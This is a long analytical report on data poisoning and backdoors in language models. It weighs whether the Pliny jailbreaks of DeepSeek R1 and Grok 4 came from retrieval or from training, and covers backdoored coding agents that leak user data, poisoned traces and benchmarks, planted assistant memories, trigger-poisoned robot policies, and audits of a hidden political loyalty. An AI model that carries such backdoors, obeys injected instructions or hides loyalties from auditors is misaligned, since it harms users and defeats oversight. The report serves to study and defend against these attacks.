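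It is also doubtful that Pliny was trying to change R1's training. In a footnote to his blog post, Banerjee writes that he knows of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories. The later report nevertheless presents the R1 episode as a successful attack. The episode would count as data poisoning only if Pliny had planted the jailbreaks for a crawler to collect, rather than publishing them for people to use.

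A similar jailbreak at about the same time made Qwen 2.5-Max, an Alibaba model, produce obscene song lyrics, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched instructions that Pliny had put online months before. Some observers called this poisoning too, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks called it indirect prompt injection and said it would be data poisoning if the model itself had learned from the repositories.

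The same online text can therefore work by either route. The case for poisoning in R1 depends heavily on the claim that no connection was involved, and Figueroa and Pliny don't document the test behind that claim.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Banerjee writes that one short phrase was enough to remove its safeguards, and he attributes this to its training on X. A public exchange about a closely related phrase points to web search instead.

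Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok 4 Various Things*, quotes the exchange in which Pliny recommended the phrase for Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version that runs several copies of the model in parallel. Another user asked which 77 websites the model had looked at first. Mowshowitz presumes that it searched for the meaning of the phrase and found Pliny's website. He also quotes Pliny noting that Grok 4 could fetch a chosen user's latest post on X, so the model could have read Pliny's text during a conversation without having trained on it.

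Retrieval may not have caused the jailbreak, since the model might have complied without the 77 websites. Grok 4 Heavy was also a different product from ordinary Grok 4. A third user soon reported that xAI had patched the problem, but this doesn't establish the cause, because a filter that blocks the phrase would work whether or not retrieval was responsible.

In another incident that month, xAI confirmed that web search had changed Grok 4's answers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces the company's statement. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to each conversation. Willison records that in the new version xAI instructed the model not to trust web or X sources about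 its own identity, behaviour or preferences. Pliny's phrase was not among the two problems that the statement described.

Grok 4 may not have needed a special phrase. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post by an independent tester, describes plain requests made on 10 and 11 July for several kinds of dangerous help. In the most complex attempt, the tester told Grok 4 to ignore extraneous instructions and gave a weak excuse about educational purposes. Grok 4 complied, often after noting in its reasoning that the request was dangerous. By 15 July xAI had added keyword filters, but the tester found that they stopped none of the methods in the post.

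The tester's post gives examples rather than a compliance rate, so it doesn't show how often Grok 4 refused. xAI didn't supply that figure at launch either. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had published no safety report for the model. There was similar evidence of weak safeguards in R1. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reported that jailbreaks other developers had long since patched still worked on DeepSeek.

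### Tests for the rival explanations

If a model fetched the jailbreak during the conversation, the effect should disappear when a tester turns off web access. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 offline. xAI did not publish Grok 4's parameters, but it sold access through an API, and one user quoted by Mowshowitz tested the model's general knowledge there without tools. A similar test of Pliny's phrase would have taken little effort. If xAI kept logs, it could also check which pages the model opened.

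Another possible explanation is that the model recognised Pliny's name. Pliny has a large following on X and GitHub, and a model that has read about a famous jailbreaker may play along when a request mentions that person, much as it can imitate a famous novelist. The model would have learned about Pliny in training, but nobody had to plant that information, and deleting Pliny's repository from the training data would not remove the news stories and discussions. A tester could try the request with other well-known jailbreakers' names, and then with an invented one. If the other famous names also work, the model is probably responding to reputation, but if only Pliny's name works, recognition and poisoning both remain possible.

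To find out whether the model was just easy to jailbreak, a tester needs to measure how often it complies with and without the suspected trigger phrase. Both tests should use the same harmful requests, and the test without the trigger should put an unrelated phrase of similar length in its place. Otherwise, the difference might be one that any unusual opening would produce.

An invented calculation shows why a single screenshot can mean so little. Suppose a backdoored model would comply with 95% of harmful requests that contain the phrase. If a model without a backdoor would comply with 60% of them, one success favours the backdoor by only

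0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 to 1.

If a model without a backdoor would comply with 1% of such requests, the same success is 95 times as likely with a backdoor as without one. Nobody published the ordinary refusal rate alongside either jailbreak, so readers could not tell how strongly its success pointed to a backdoor.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
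| Retrieval | Repeat the request with web access off | The effect disappears | Anyone with R1's parameters or tool-free access to Grok 4 |
| A recognised name | Use other jailbreakers' names | Other famous names work, but invented ones do not | The same people |
| Weak refusals | Replace the phrase and keep the harmful request | The model complies about as often | The same people |
| Poisoning | Train matching copies with and without the suspected text | Only the copy trained on the text responds to the phrase | In practice, the developer |

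Testers also had to run these tests on Grok 4 quickly, because xAI was changing the product within days of its release. A later failure to reproduce the jailbreak would be weak evidence about the original model. R1's published parameters don't change, so outsiders can still run the first three tests on them.

Even if R1 responded offline to Pliny's name alone, and far more often than to a control phrase, outsiders would still have to establish where it learned the response. DeepSeek could search its training data for the repository. If the text were absent, R1 could not have learned the response from it. Finding the text would show that R1 had been exposed to it, but not that it had weakened R1's refusals.

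*Jailbreaking AGI*, a set of podcast notes from Latent Space, reports that a decorative text pattern from Pliny's jailbreaks now appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages because models have absorbed it. If that is right, some developer probably trained a model on text containing the pattern. But a model can learn to reproduce the pattern without becoming more willing to answer harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models that willingness through pretraining text and failed.

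The comparison in the table's last row would give the most direct proof. Training two full copies of a commercial model would be extremely expensive, so a developer would more likely train a saved checkpoint further, once with the suspected text and once without. Banerjee suggests another check that only a developer could do, which is to run the whole training set through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. This might reveal the trigger as well as the backdoor, but it would also take a lot of computing, and the developer would need to be sure that nobody had since altered the stored data.

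Publishing a model's parameters doesn't solve this problem. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, an expert named Messing points out that outsiders don't know what was in the pretraining data even for Meta's open-weight Llama models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check whether Pliny's repository passed the company's filters, how many copies the model was trained on, or at which stage of training. Nobody outside xAI can check these things for Pliny's posts either.

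On the public evidence, the Grok 4 jailbreak looks more like retrieval combined with weak refusals than poisoning. R1 is harder to judge. If its jailbreak worked offline, as claimed, retrieval can't explain it, but name recognition and weak refusals still could. The cause matters because a company can limit retrieval by restricting which sites its model may read, whereas a weakness in R1's parameters would be present in every downloaded copy.

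### The Pravda network

People also confused retrieval with training in a dispute about Pravda, a network of roughly 150 pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) said the network had published more than 3.6 million articles in a year and was flooding search results and web crawlers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. An audit of answers can't establish that, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article it has just found.

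In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, so at least 3% mentioned such a site without repeating disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search turns up propaganda instead.

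The 5% and 33% figures are hard to compare because the two audits used different prompts and, according to Banerjee, NewsGuard did not release its prompts. Lawfare treats deliberate "LLM grooming" as a real tactic, separate from accidental exposure to false stories. The two accounts are compatible, since the network's owners may well want to influence training data while the false answers people have seen come mostly from search. Asking the same questions with search turned off would also help, because a model that still repeats a false claim must have either learned it in training or made it up.

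Banerjee writes that he has found no good evidence that Pravda's articles have entered training data and affected models, and notes that chatbots sometimes find them through web search. His claim about Grok 4 doesn't meet the standard of evidence he applies to Pravda. Pravda is also a different kind of case, because the concern is that models will repeat false claims, not that they will accept requests they should refuse.

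These accounts include no confirmed incident from 2026 in which poisoned training data made a deployed component accept an attacker's requests. Banerjee and Aarne's 2026 report uses the 2025 R1 episode. Such an incident may still have occurred in 2026. Banerjee observes that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it, and the company that could confirm a poisoning attack is usually the one whose product would lose customers' trust.

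## Which deployed systems are exposed

Nobody can estimate the risk to a deployed component from past cases, because there are no confirmed incidents. An assessor can still judge how exposed a component is by asking who can influence the data it learns from, what it may do without a person's approval, and who would notice if it accepted a request it should have refused.

### Three questions about exposure

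The staff who fine-tune a component can influence its data. If the component started as a downloaded model, so can the model's developer and everyone whose text the developer collected. The risk from each of them depends on what they control. In Tong and colleagues' experiments with judges, an attacker who could change only the text of some examples achieved little, but one who could also change the scores and choose the examples succeeded with every trigger. By that standard, the contractor who prepares a shop's archive of refund decisions is a greater risk than the customers who write the requests.

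The loss that one wrongly accepted request can cause depends on what the component is allowed to do without further approval. If a refund model can pay out at most $100 per request, each wrong acceptance loses at most $100. A model that can run any command on a company's servers could leak the whole customer database after accepting a single request.

Wrong acceptances are hard to notice partly because nobody complains about them. A customer will complain about a wrongly refused refund but not a wrongly paid one, so an organisation that relies on complaints won't learn that a component has become too lenient. Spam filters are an exception because the recipient sees the mistake.

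Where nobody complains, the organisation has to check for itself. Suppose a shop reviews a randomly chosen share q of its approvals, and the reviewer recognises a wrongful one with probability d. The expected number of wrongful approvals, up to and including the first one that the reviewer catches, is

1 / (q × d).

If the shop reviews 2% of approvals and the reviewer recognises half of the wrongful ones, the expected number of wrongful approvals by the time one is recognised is 1 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 100, or $8,000 if each refund is $80. These figures are invented, and a real loss would probably be larger, because a reviewer who finds one wrongful approval will usually take it for an ordinary mistake. Reviewing twice as many approvals would halve the expected loss. But later review can't prevent the harm from an action that does all its damage the first time, so a person needs to approve such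 actions before the component takes them.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are among the most exposed components, because many parties handle their training data and they can run commands. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets as points where an attacker could tamper with an agent. Of these, only checkpoints and datasets determine what the model has learned, since a malicious package or template acts from outside the model.

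The survey also cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A coding agent that refuses fewer dangerous requests after fine-tuning has therefore not necessarily been poisoned. To find out, the developer would have to compare it with a copy fine-tuned on similar data from a trusted source.

Minnich and colleagues work in Microsoft's Defender research group and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. They warn about the supply chain for post-training, meaning the datasets and models that developers get from others and build on. A poisoned dataset or model checkpoint can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker runs programs on someone else's computer.

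A developer is more likely to find poisoning in a dataset than in a model checkpoint, because people can read or search a dataset before training. With a checkpoint, the developer can only test how the model behaves or analyse its weights, and whoever published it may have controlled all of its training.

In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin of ServiceNow, a workplace software company, measured attacks through datasets and checkpoints on two other kinds of agent, one that uses software tools and one that browses the web. Poisoning as few as 2% of the training records made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

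The poisoned agents also got better at their ordinary tasks, and Boisvert and colleagues point out that a developer might choose such a model for that reason. But Zhan and colleagues' largest agent lost most of its programming ability when they planted a backdoor. A developer therefore can't infer much about whether a model is poisoned from a rise or fall in its ordinary scores.

Boisvert and colleagues found that their backdoors in downloaded models remained effective after extensive fine-tuning on clean data, whereas clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors. The two studies used different agents, tasks and attacker-chosen actions, so either result could be the better guide to a given product. A company therefore cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded agent.

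Boisvert and colleagues tested another attack, which poisons the step-by-step records of an agent's work, called traces. Developers often have a capable agent carry out many tasks, then fine-tune another model on its traces. In this experiment, the attacker controlled a website that the first agent visited. The agent followed hidden instructions on the site but still finished its task, so its trace looked like a valid example and entered the training data. The second model then learned the unwanted action along with the useful ones.

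Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, this behaviour can persist after the website is gone, because the second model has learned it. A developer who keeps every trace with a correct final result will also keep those in which the model followed the attacker's request along the way, so someone has to check the steps too.

Users are unlikely to notice when a poisoned agent leaks their data. In Boisvert and colleagues' illustration, a product manager asks an agent for a strategy memo and gets a good one, but the agent also sends confidential figures to an attacker. Each action looks like an ordinary exchange with another service, and sending the figures is wrong only because the manager didn't want them to go there.

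Some agents improve by rewriting their own tools and keeping the versions that do best on a benchmark, a set of test tasks. Whoever writes the benchmark can influence what these agents learn. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports tests with poisoned benchmarks. When the benchmark allowed a backdoor in the code but did not require one, neither of the two models tested produced agents that wrote it. When hidden tests could be passed only with the backdoor, the best-scoring agent included it in 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks.

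That 40% is uncertain because it reflects only 12 successes in 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The experiment also covered only four generations of self-modification, and nobody knows whether longer runs would strengthen the habit. In a separate test, a poisoned benchmark taught agents a careless habit instead of a backdoor. On new tasks, they loaded configuration files unsafely even though the safe way would have been enough. A reviewer could easily mistake this for ordinary bad programming.

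An attacker may not need to tamper with an agent's training. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a June 2026 attack that used a compromised contributor account to add a malicious change to one of Microsoft's code repositories. The change included configuration files that ran a program that stole login credentials when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. The attack worked through the software around the model and did not depend on the model's training or decisions.

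Both kinds of attack do less damage if the agent runs in an isolated environment without access to valuable credentials. This is a good reason to restrict agents even where poisoning seems unlikely. Human approval helps less if the reviewer has to approve hundreds of commands a day and stops reading them.

### Downloaded models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of that use was hard to track. The committees drew on hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories, and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight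 AI draws rebuke*). They call the three companies' cases "illustrative, not exhaustive" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*).

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) cites a report's figures on the use of Chinese models at Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each incurred at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs.

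DoorDash's count leaves out deployments below the $5,000 threshold, but a cheap component can still make important decisions. Spending records don't help much either, because the models are free to download. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer.

These figures show how widely two companies use the models, but exposure also depends on what each component does. A component that only writes summaries can't approve a request, but an employee who reads the summary instead of the full case may approve one because of it. The assistant that talks to guests and hosts is much more exposed if it can issue refunds than if it can only answer questions. Staff can read only a small fraction of the 80,000 daily exchanges.

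The committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the model on American servers. However, this does not remove a backdoor, which is in the model's parameters and works the same way on any server.

### Dependence and evidence of poisoning

Much of the committees' argument is about dependence on a supplier. They compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months. Such dependence would be a serious problem even if every model were free of backdoors. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, similarly argues that wide adoption creates dependence and spreads security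 weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026).

The committees found that the models can behave differently from other models in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is a reason to improve the tests, but it does not amount to finding a backdoor. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), the journalist Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. The 2025 DeepSeek R1 episode is not a clear exception, because its cause is uncertain and the person suspected of planting the text was an outside jailbreaker.

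The lack of a documented case is only weakly reassuring, because a good backdoor is hard to find. A commentary in the national security publication War on the Rocks argues that a model of moderate size could pass any certification and still contain a backdoor. The same is true of American models, so this possibility isn't evidence against Chinese models in particular.

The result closest to evidence of a hidden condition comes from tests of coding models. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that researchers had four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 write, audit and modify about 460,000 lines of code in total. The prompts presented the user as a developer for a US defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor. Three of the four Chinese models left more security flaws in their code when the supposed user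 worked for the US government.

A backdoor with a natural trigger might look like this from outside. *What's in America's Code?*, apparently the researchers' own account of the tests, reports no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. There are innocent explanations. A model writes different code when the description of the user changes, and it may have learned to associate government work with older or more complicated software, in which flaws are common.

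The Russian and Chinese prompts could help identify the cause. If the flaws also increase for a Russian defence contractor, the likely cause is the subject of defence, not the user's country. An increase for American users alone would be more suspicious, but it would not establish who caused it or at which stage of training. The researchers also ran the models both through cloud services and on their own machines, so an effect that appears on both can't come from a provider's server changing the answers.

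If a coding model writes less secure code for a company's kind of work, the company has enough reason to reject it, even without knowing the cause.

Political censorship, which critics of Chinese models often mention alongside backdoors, is much easier to test for because testers know which topics to ask about. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China, while a model distilled from it (trained to imitate it) acknowledged the evidence. The researchers found that such derived models don't always keep the original's censorship. This gives little reason to think that they would also lose a backdoor, and nobody could run the same comparison for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

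A model's country of origin may also matter less than who last changed the copy. According to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face in March 2026, with more than 100,000 derivatives that other people had made from Alibaba's originals. A firm that downloads a derivative is trusting Alibaba, the person who made the derivative, and whoever supplied that person's data.

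Someone who can change a copy of a model doesn't need to poison any data. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers added a backdoor to a capable agent model by directly editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. They also found that advanced AI agents could detect such edits. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

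A firm that wants Alibaba's original model can detect such edits by comparing its copy's checksum with the original's. Comparing checksums doesn't help with a derivative, because its parameters are supposed to differ from the original's. Ordinary malware scanning doesn't help either, because it looks for harmful code in the files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model's harmful behaviour is in its parameters. Finding it therefore takes a different kind of scan.

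### Government

Banerjee and Aarne argue that government adoption makes poisoning a national security problem. They cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They overstate this result in their summary, where they write that over 60% use it daily.

Between August 2022 and August 2023, the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion, and the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. The average potential value per contract grew from about $1.1 million to about $6.5 million. Potential value is the most that the department might pay, so actual spending could be much lower. The figures also predate most of today's agents, so they are better evidence of early growth than of how much the department uses AI in 2026.

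Even current figures of this kind would be a poor measure of exposure, because an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as an AI user just as much as one who relies on a component to approve payments. An inventory would be more useful, listing each component, where its model and training data came from, what it may do on its own, and who reviews its decisions. The House committees make a related recommendation for Chinese models under the heading "Know What Is Running".

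Some government departments have banned Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, according to a Slashdot summary of CNBC's reporting, while US companies remain free to use them. A department that bans these models could still buy a contractor's product that contains one. The House committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work, which would cover such products. But a ban based on origin doesn't prevent an American developer's model from learning from poisoned web pages, or an insider from tampering with it.

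Banerjee and Aarne describe several possible consequences for government, without claiming that any has happened. An analyst might rely on a model that regularly underestimates an adversary, coding agents might put flaws into critical infrastructure, and a backdoored autonomous weapon might spare certain targets. The analyst's model takes no action itself, but its error could last for years because intelligence estimates often can't be tested quickly. People would notice the weapon's failure at once, but they might well blame a sensor fault. An agency that reviewed both systems the same way would probably miss one of the problems.

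### Assistants with memory

Many AI assistants have a memory, where they keep notes about a user for later conversations. Researchers at Microsoft found companies trying to add their own notes to it. A company's website has a button for getting an AI summary of a page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

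The researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for creating the links were freely available, which probably explains how the practice spread.

Microsoft counted only attempts, so its figures don't include how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how often a saved note changed a recommendation. The researchers write that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count also covers only email traffic, so the practice could be much more common on the web.

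Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it is a form of prompt injection rather than data poisoning, because the assistant's parameters don't change. The injected text lasts longer than usual because the system saves it and includes it in later conversations.

| | Poisoned training | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The model's parameters, through its training data | Notes stored for one user |
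| Whom it can affect | Everyone who uses the model | That user |
| Where to look for it | The training data and the model's behaviour | The user's list of saved memories |
| How to remove it | Retrain, repair or replace the model | Delete the note |

A user who suspects a planted memory can repeat the question with memory turned off. If the assistant stops favouring the company, the stored note is the likely cause. If it still favours the company, the preference may come from training, a web search or the company's good reputation.

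Any website can try to plant a memory in an assistant, and the user only has to click once. Planted memories are easy to remove, but the user is often the only person in a position to notice them. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks a summary button and forgets about it, then weeks later asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers and signs a large contract on its advice. The finance chief had a chance to catch the mistake before signing, but that chance would be lost if the assistant could place the order itself.

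The researchers also warn that the company's harmless-looking promotion could benefit people outside the company. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust text that strangers post there and become more willing to accept their instructions.

### Robots

Robots increasingly learn from recorded demonstrations that hobbyists and laboratories share online. In *The Implications of Data Poisoning on Open Source Robotics*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested how few bad demonstrations it would take to disable a robot. They used smolVLA, a small open-source model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. The arm had to pick up a toy brick and place it on a marked square within 30 seconds.

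The attacker could add poisoned demonstrations to a shared dataset. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned three copies of the model on the same 320 clean demonstrations plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. They ran each copy on a real robot arm 30 times with ordinary instructions and 90 times with the trigger somewhere in the instruction.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
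|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned demonstrations, less than 1% of the total, the arm moved to a fixed position and never completed the task when the trigger was present. With one poisoned demonstration, it still moved roughly correctly but rarely succeeded.

In the top row, the trigger lowered even the clean model's success rate to 27.8%, presumably because unfamiliar words in the instruction confused it. The single poisoned demonstration therefore accounts only for the fall from 27.8% to 6.7% (25 successes to 6), not the whole fall from 50%. Bühler and Schutera also trained only one model at each level. In Pallakonda and colleagues' agents, the random seed alone could change the result greatly, so another robot model with one poisoned demonstration might behave quite differently.

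The study is about disabling a robot, which is nearly the opposite of making it accept a harmful request. But it suggests that a robot model can learn a trigger from very few examples, at least for an action as simple as holding one position. A harmful task would require different movements depending on the camera images, and might take many more examples to learn. Bühler and Schutera leave such attacks to future work.

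They also estimate what an attack on the LeRobot community's shared data would take. That collection had about 22,900 demonstrations in 481 datasets, so poisoning 1% of it would take about 230 demonstrations. The estimate assumes that the poisoned share has to stay the same as the data grows. If success depended on the number of poisoned demonstrations instead, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments with language models, far fewer would be enough. The robot experiment doesn't show which is true, because the amount of clean data never changed.

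A person standing next to the arm would see it freeze, but one failed attempt would not seem unusual in a robot that fails half the time. To detect the backdoor, someone would have to notice that the arm always stopped in the same position, and only after certain instructions. The owner of a single robot on a workbench might notice this fairly soon, but it could take much longer in a warehouse that restarts stalled machines automatically.

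## Reading the training data and questioning the finished model

A shop that fine-tunes a refund model can check for poisoning before customers use it, both by inspecting the training data and by questioning the trained model. In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger tried both checks on the Qwen-2.5 versions that encourage extreme, harmful acts in favour of one politician when a user already seems inclined towards such acts.

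Models of all three sizes did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition. When the condition was absent or the politician was someone else, they did it in at most 2.5%. An auditor could find many examples of the behavior, but only in unusual conversations.

### Five levels of knowledge

The auditors could send text to the models and read the replies but couldn't examine the parameters. Lamerton and Roger set five levels of advance knowledge and tried five questioning methods at each level, with ten prepared prompts per method and three replies per prompt. The table shows totals across the three model sizes.

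| Level | What the auditor knows | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Level 1, and that models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | Level 2, and the condition that activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | Level 2, and the politician it favours | 21 of 450 (4.7%) |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 52 of 450 (11.6%) |

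The simplest method was to ask the model directly about its loyalty. In two others, the auditor wrote the first words of either the model's reply or a supposedly private note in which the model planned its reply, then let the model continue. In another, the auditor dropped the chat format and had the model continue a piece of text. In the last, the auditor wrote an opening message and the model then wrote both sides of the conversation.

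Knowing whom the model favoured helped more than knowing when it would act. The best result at level 4 was 17% (5 of 30 replies), which came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. At level 3, no method worked on any model.

Even the modest rates at levels 4 and 5 depended on grading with a full description of the loyalty. Another language model compared each reply with that description, and Lamerton and Roger then checked its positive results by hand. Of 106 positive results across all the models they audited, 35 were wrong. Models questioned this way often invent a hidden goal that fits the question, and a real auditor would have no description to check a confession against.

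Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model, and ran it 20 times per model at each level. At the first four levels, its scores barely distinguished the trained models from the originals. At level 5, people who read the conversations saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of those with trained models, depending on model size. But they also saw it in 70% of conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no hidden loyalty but was easy to lead into extreme answers.

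An auditor therefore needs a comparison. When Lamerton and Roger put the fixed questions to the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5 with other politicians' names, 4% to 8% of replies appeared to reveal a loyalty, compared with 18% for the right name. This can confirm a suspicion, but it is an expensive way to search for one. With 200 possible politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need

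200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 conversations.

The audits may also have failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. It appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the test set, and in three further models trained on more diluted poison, it appeared in only 3 of 60 conversations at level 5. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make it more reliable. That would make the model more dangerous, but it might also help an auditor who came close to the right condition notice signs of the loyalty.

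### A second model as reader

For the other check, Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of the three diluted training sets and rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They did not tell it about the politician or the condition.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
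|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision here is the share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned. It fell as clean data diluted the poison, but the reader gave its top rating to two clean conversations in every sample, so it made no more false alarms than before. There was simply less poison to find. If f is the poisoned share, r the share of poisoned examples that the reader flags and a its false alarm rate, then

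precision = f × r / (f × r + (1 − f) × a).

A random sample of 100 conversations from the first set should contain about 12 poisoned ones, and the reader caught 5 of them. This suggests r is roughly 40% and a is roughly 2%, although the small counts make both figures uncertain.

If these rates held for a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, the reader would flag about 20 poisoned examples and 99 clean ones. A person could look through all 119 in a day. In a set of a million examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, it would flag about 400 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones. The method suits a small firm that has its whole dataset read, but is laborious for a large developer.

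Sampling takes less work but, like random test requests at the refund desk, usually misses rare poison. Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, but the reader would probably flag a couple of examples in a clean dataset too. The investigation succeeds only if a person can recognise the poison when they read it.

### Why acceptance may be harder to find

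The poisoned conversations in this study were easy to recognise because many showed an assistant encouraging political violence. But a false record in a refund archive looks like any other approval, and the poisoned replies in the agreement-only attacks on chat models contained nothing harmful.

Accepting an attacker's requests is also a simpler behaviour to teach. A backdoor that approves refunds has one signal and one response, which puts it at the narrow end of both scales in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Lamerton and Roger trained a similar backdoor, with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, for comparison. It worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the secret loyalty needed about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. Someone reading the training data would therefore have far fewer poisoned examples to find. Lamerton and Roger don't report an audit of this simpler backdoor.

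An acceptance backdoor also may not favour anyone an auditor could name, and questioning worked only with such a name. The trigger may be arbitrary too. If it could be any three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion candidates. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers by working backwards from a known bad behaviour, with access to the model's internals. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, and they studied only triggers with a meaning, not arbitrary strings.

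*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that a trigger makes questioning less effective. It tested models whose fine-tuning data had been poisoned to give them a liking for a particular person, country or religion. When the liking was always present, direct questioning flagged a problem in 100% of tests, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. Direct questioning did much worse when the liking depended on a trigger.

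Many components can't be questioned in this way. A reranker or reward model returns a score, so an auditor can only send it test cases. Testing is easier because a wrong acceptance is usually easy to define. The shop knows which refund claims its policy forbids, so any approval of one is worth investigating. A badly trained backdoor may also be easier to detect because it responds to inputs without the trigger. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor responded to up to 21% of such inputs early in training, though this fell to 1% as training continued.

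### What filters catch

A data filter removes suspicious examples before training. It may search for unusual words, compare examples with one another, or use a language model to review them. A strict threshold for removal also discards useful data. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a filter would remove 100 billion tokens from a clean set of 10 trillion.

Banerjee and Aarne use a simple calculation to argue that filters need extraordinary accuracy. They suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor and that a filter removes 99.9% of the poison. For 250 documents to get through, the attacker must then place

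250 / (1 − 0.999) = 250,000

documents in the unfiltered data. In a hypothetical training set of 100 trillion tokens, they put this at about 0.00029% of the text. With a 99% filter, 25,000 documents would do.

These small percentages are less alarming than they look, because the better filter multiplies the attacker's work by 1,000 in the same calculation. The starting figure is also doubtful, because 250 documents were enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish but not for the one in the command-line agents.

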